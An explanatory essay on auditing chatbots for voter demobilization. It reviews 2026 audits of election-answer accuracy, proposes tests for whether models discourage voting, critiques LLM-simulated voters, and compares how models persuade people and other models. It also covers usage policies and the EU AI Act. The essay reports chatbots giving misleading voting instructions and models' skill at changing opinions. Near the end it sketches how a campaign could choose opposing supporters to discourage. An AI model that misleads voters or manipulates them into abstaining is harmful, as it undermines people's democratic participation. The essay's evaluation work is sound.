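An audit examines a chatbot's answers without showing them to voters. An audit for demobilization should check whether the model agrees to write messages urging people not to vote, whether it discourages users from voting when they haven't asked it to, and whether it gives wrong voting instructions. The 2026 audits of election answers focused mainly on accuracy, and therefore on the third check.

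Their failure rates ran from 0% to 90%, largely because they counted different things. The highest figure comes from Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Of the answers about elections, 90% fell short on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

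The lowest error rates come from States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, which tested common questions about registering and voting. In late 2025, 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained errors. In a second round in early 2026, neither made any verifiable factual errors, but they directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time, and many accurate answers left out something a voter would need.

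*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, examined 2,400 responses from six widely used models. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed* that 29% of the answers to ordinary questions in English were faulty. Most of these were incomplete or unclear, but 6% of all the answers were outdated and another 6% inaccurate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate answers 89% of the time, compared with 64% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 61% for Meta's Muse Spark, which twice gave the wrong date for election day.

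Another audit looked at which chatbot mistakes could keep someone from voting. The consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots in October for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, and ChatGPT's one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

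The 13.9% is close to the 12% of English answers that de la Fuente and colleagues found outdated or inaccurate, which makes both figures more believable. The 5.9% is more useful here, because many errors have little to do with turnout. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots produced for addresses in every US county. One listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist. That would confuse a voter, but it is less likely to stop anyone from voting than a registration deadline listed as a week later than it is.

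An audit can measure the 5.9% rate of misleading answers, but not its effect on turnout. Suppose a million people ask how to vote, 5.9% get a misleading answer, and one in twenty of those fails to vote because of it. That would be 2,950 lost votes, or about 0.3 percentage points of turnout in the group. The "one in twenty" is a guess, since we don't know how many people would check the answer elsewhere or vote early anyway.

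Errors could also affect one side more than the other. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit, 55% of Spanish answers were inaccurate or incomplete. If Spanish speakers in a district mostly favour one candidate, worse answers in Spanish could reduce turnout more among that candidate's supporters, even if the model has no political bias.

The same audit included leading questions, such as how many noncitizens vote in Ohio without getting caught. The models rejected the premise in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and supported it in 1% and 2%. This eases one concern, that models could keep people from voting by making them distrust the count.

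### Testing for discouragement itself

Auditors could test whether a chatbot discourages voting unprompted by asking it questions such as "Is it worth voting if my candidate is ten points behind?" They would count how many answers give reasons to stay home and how many of those also give reasons to vote. If none of 1,000 answers is discouraging, the true rate is probably below about 0.3%. A chatbot that has ten million conversations about voting could still give up to 30,000 discouraging answers at that rate.

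Auditors could ask each model to write a message urging Democrats not to vote, then make the same request for Republicans. If a model agreed to one request much more often than the other, people could use it to discourage one party's voters more easily.

Refusing every such request isn't obviously right, though. In an Italian referendum that needs a majority turnout, urging people to stay home is an ordinary campaign tactic, and opposition parties sometimes boycott elections they consider rigged. Auditors should therefore give separate scores to honest arguments for abstaining, lies about the date or the rules, and targeting, such as a request for messages that will keep young Black voters at home.

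### Simulated voters

Simulation would remove the ethical problem if artificial voters behaved like real ones. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* helps check whether they do because it imitates a real experiment with 61 million Facebook users. In both, some users saw a message encouraging them to vote, and others saw a version that also identified people they knew who were voting.

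The simulation correctly showed that the version with familiar names worked better, but its effect sizes were wrong. That version's direct effect on turnout was 3.9 percentage points in the simulation and 0.39 on Facebook. The simulated users had weeks of exposure and the real ones had a single day, which may explain part of the tenfold gap.

The simulation also underestimated how far the effect spread. On Facebook, the message produced about 4.7 extra votes among other people for each vote it produced directly, compared with about 0.4 in the simulation. Dividing by ten to correct the direct effect would therefore make the spillover even less realistic.

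The simulated voters' final choices closely matched their earlier intentions, and the article treats this as evidence that stated intentions are reliable. But the last prompt gave each simulated voter its most recent likelihood of voting and told it to take that into account, so the prompt largely produced the match. Real people are less consistent. More than half of the small group who told interviewers in 2008 that they wouldn't vote later voted.

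Both versions of the simulated message encouraged voting, with the slogan "VOTE OR BE SILENCED!", so the results don't show how simulated voters would respond to discouragement. Researchers could test this by showing them the advertisements from Acronym's 2020 campaign, which barely changed overall turnout among real voters. If simulated turnout fell by several percentage points, the simulation would be too sensitive to use.

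### When one model persuades another

Some safety evaluations replace the voter with a second model and measure whether the first can change the second's opinion. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes such a test and shows how much replacing people with a model affects the results. Models tried to change the opinions of 8,913 people on nine subjects, including nuclear energy and self-driving cars, and then did the same with OpenAI's o4-mini. The table shows how often each model succeeded with people and with o4-mini.

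| Persuading model | People | o4-mini as the voter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4% | 85.6% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.2% | 61.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 47.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.1% | 49.1% |

The artificial voter was easier to persuade than people, by about 24 points on average. Researchers can't correct for this by subtracting 24 points, because the gap depends on which model is doing the persuading. It is almost zero for o4-mini and 46 points for GPT-4o, which was second worst at persuading people and second best at persuading the artificial voter.

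Shanghai AI Lab says the two sets of results follow a similar trend, which might make artificial voters useful after some correction. The correlation in the table is about 0.5, but with only nine models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. The test may therefore rank models fairly well or hardly at all.

A second test used ballot measures, such as one on app-based drivers' benefits. The persuading models succeeded between 56.8% and 97.2% of the time. The artificial voter had to support or oppose the measure at the end and couldn't abstain, so the test couldn't detect discouragement.

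Researchers could easily add "would not vote" to the answers available to a language model playing a voter. But the model doesn't have to queue and has no habit of voting, so its choice to abstain would be weak evidence of what a person would do. The test could still help researchers find arguments worth examining, for example if one persuading model starts giving reasons to stay home when it fails to win someone over.

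### What companies and the EU prohibit or measure

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban "demobilization activities" along with political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. Anthropic described the new rules in its 2025 usage policy revision as a ban on uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. That description covers a lie about the election date more clearly than an honest argument for not voting.

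Usage policies govern what customers do with a model, but testing whether its ordinary answers make people less willing to vote is a matter for the frameworks that companies use to evaluate models. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it would address it by other means, such as its usage rules. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The threshold covers large changes in beliefs and behaviour, so in principle it includes abstention.

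Shanghai AI Lab's framework defines persuasion and manipulation by shifts in "human or model opinions." A chatbot that kept a candidate's supporters at home without changing their opinion of the candidate could look safe under that measure. Most of the models the lab tested still fell in the framework's "yellow zone," which calls for stronger precautions, because they were good at changing opinions.

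The list of high-risk AI systems in the European Union's AI Act includes those intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or people's voting behaviour when they exercise their vote. High-risk status brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A chatbot built to keep one party's supporters at home would seem to qualify, since it aims to change the outcome. It is less clear whether the wording about voting behaviour covers it, because someone who abstains isn't exercising a vote.

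Whether the provision applies depends on what a system is for. A general assistant that makes its users slightly more cynical isn't intended to influence voting, so this part of the Act probably wouldn't apply to it, even if many people didn't vote as a result. The Act also leaves out campaign tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organising canvassers. A campaign could use such a tool to choose which of its opponent's supporters to discourage, then have volunteers deliver the message.
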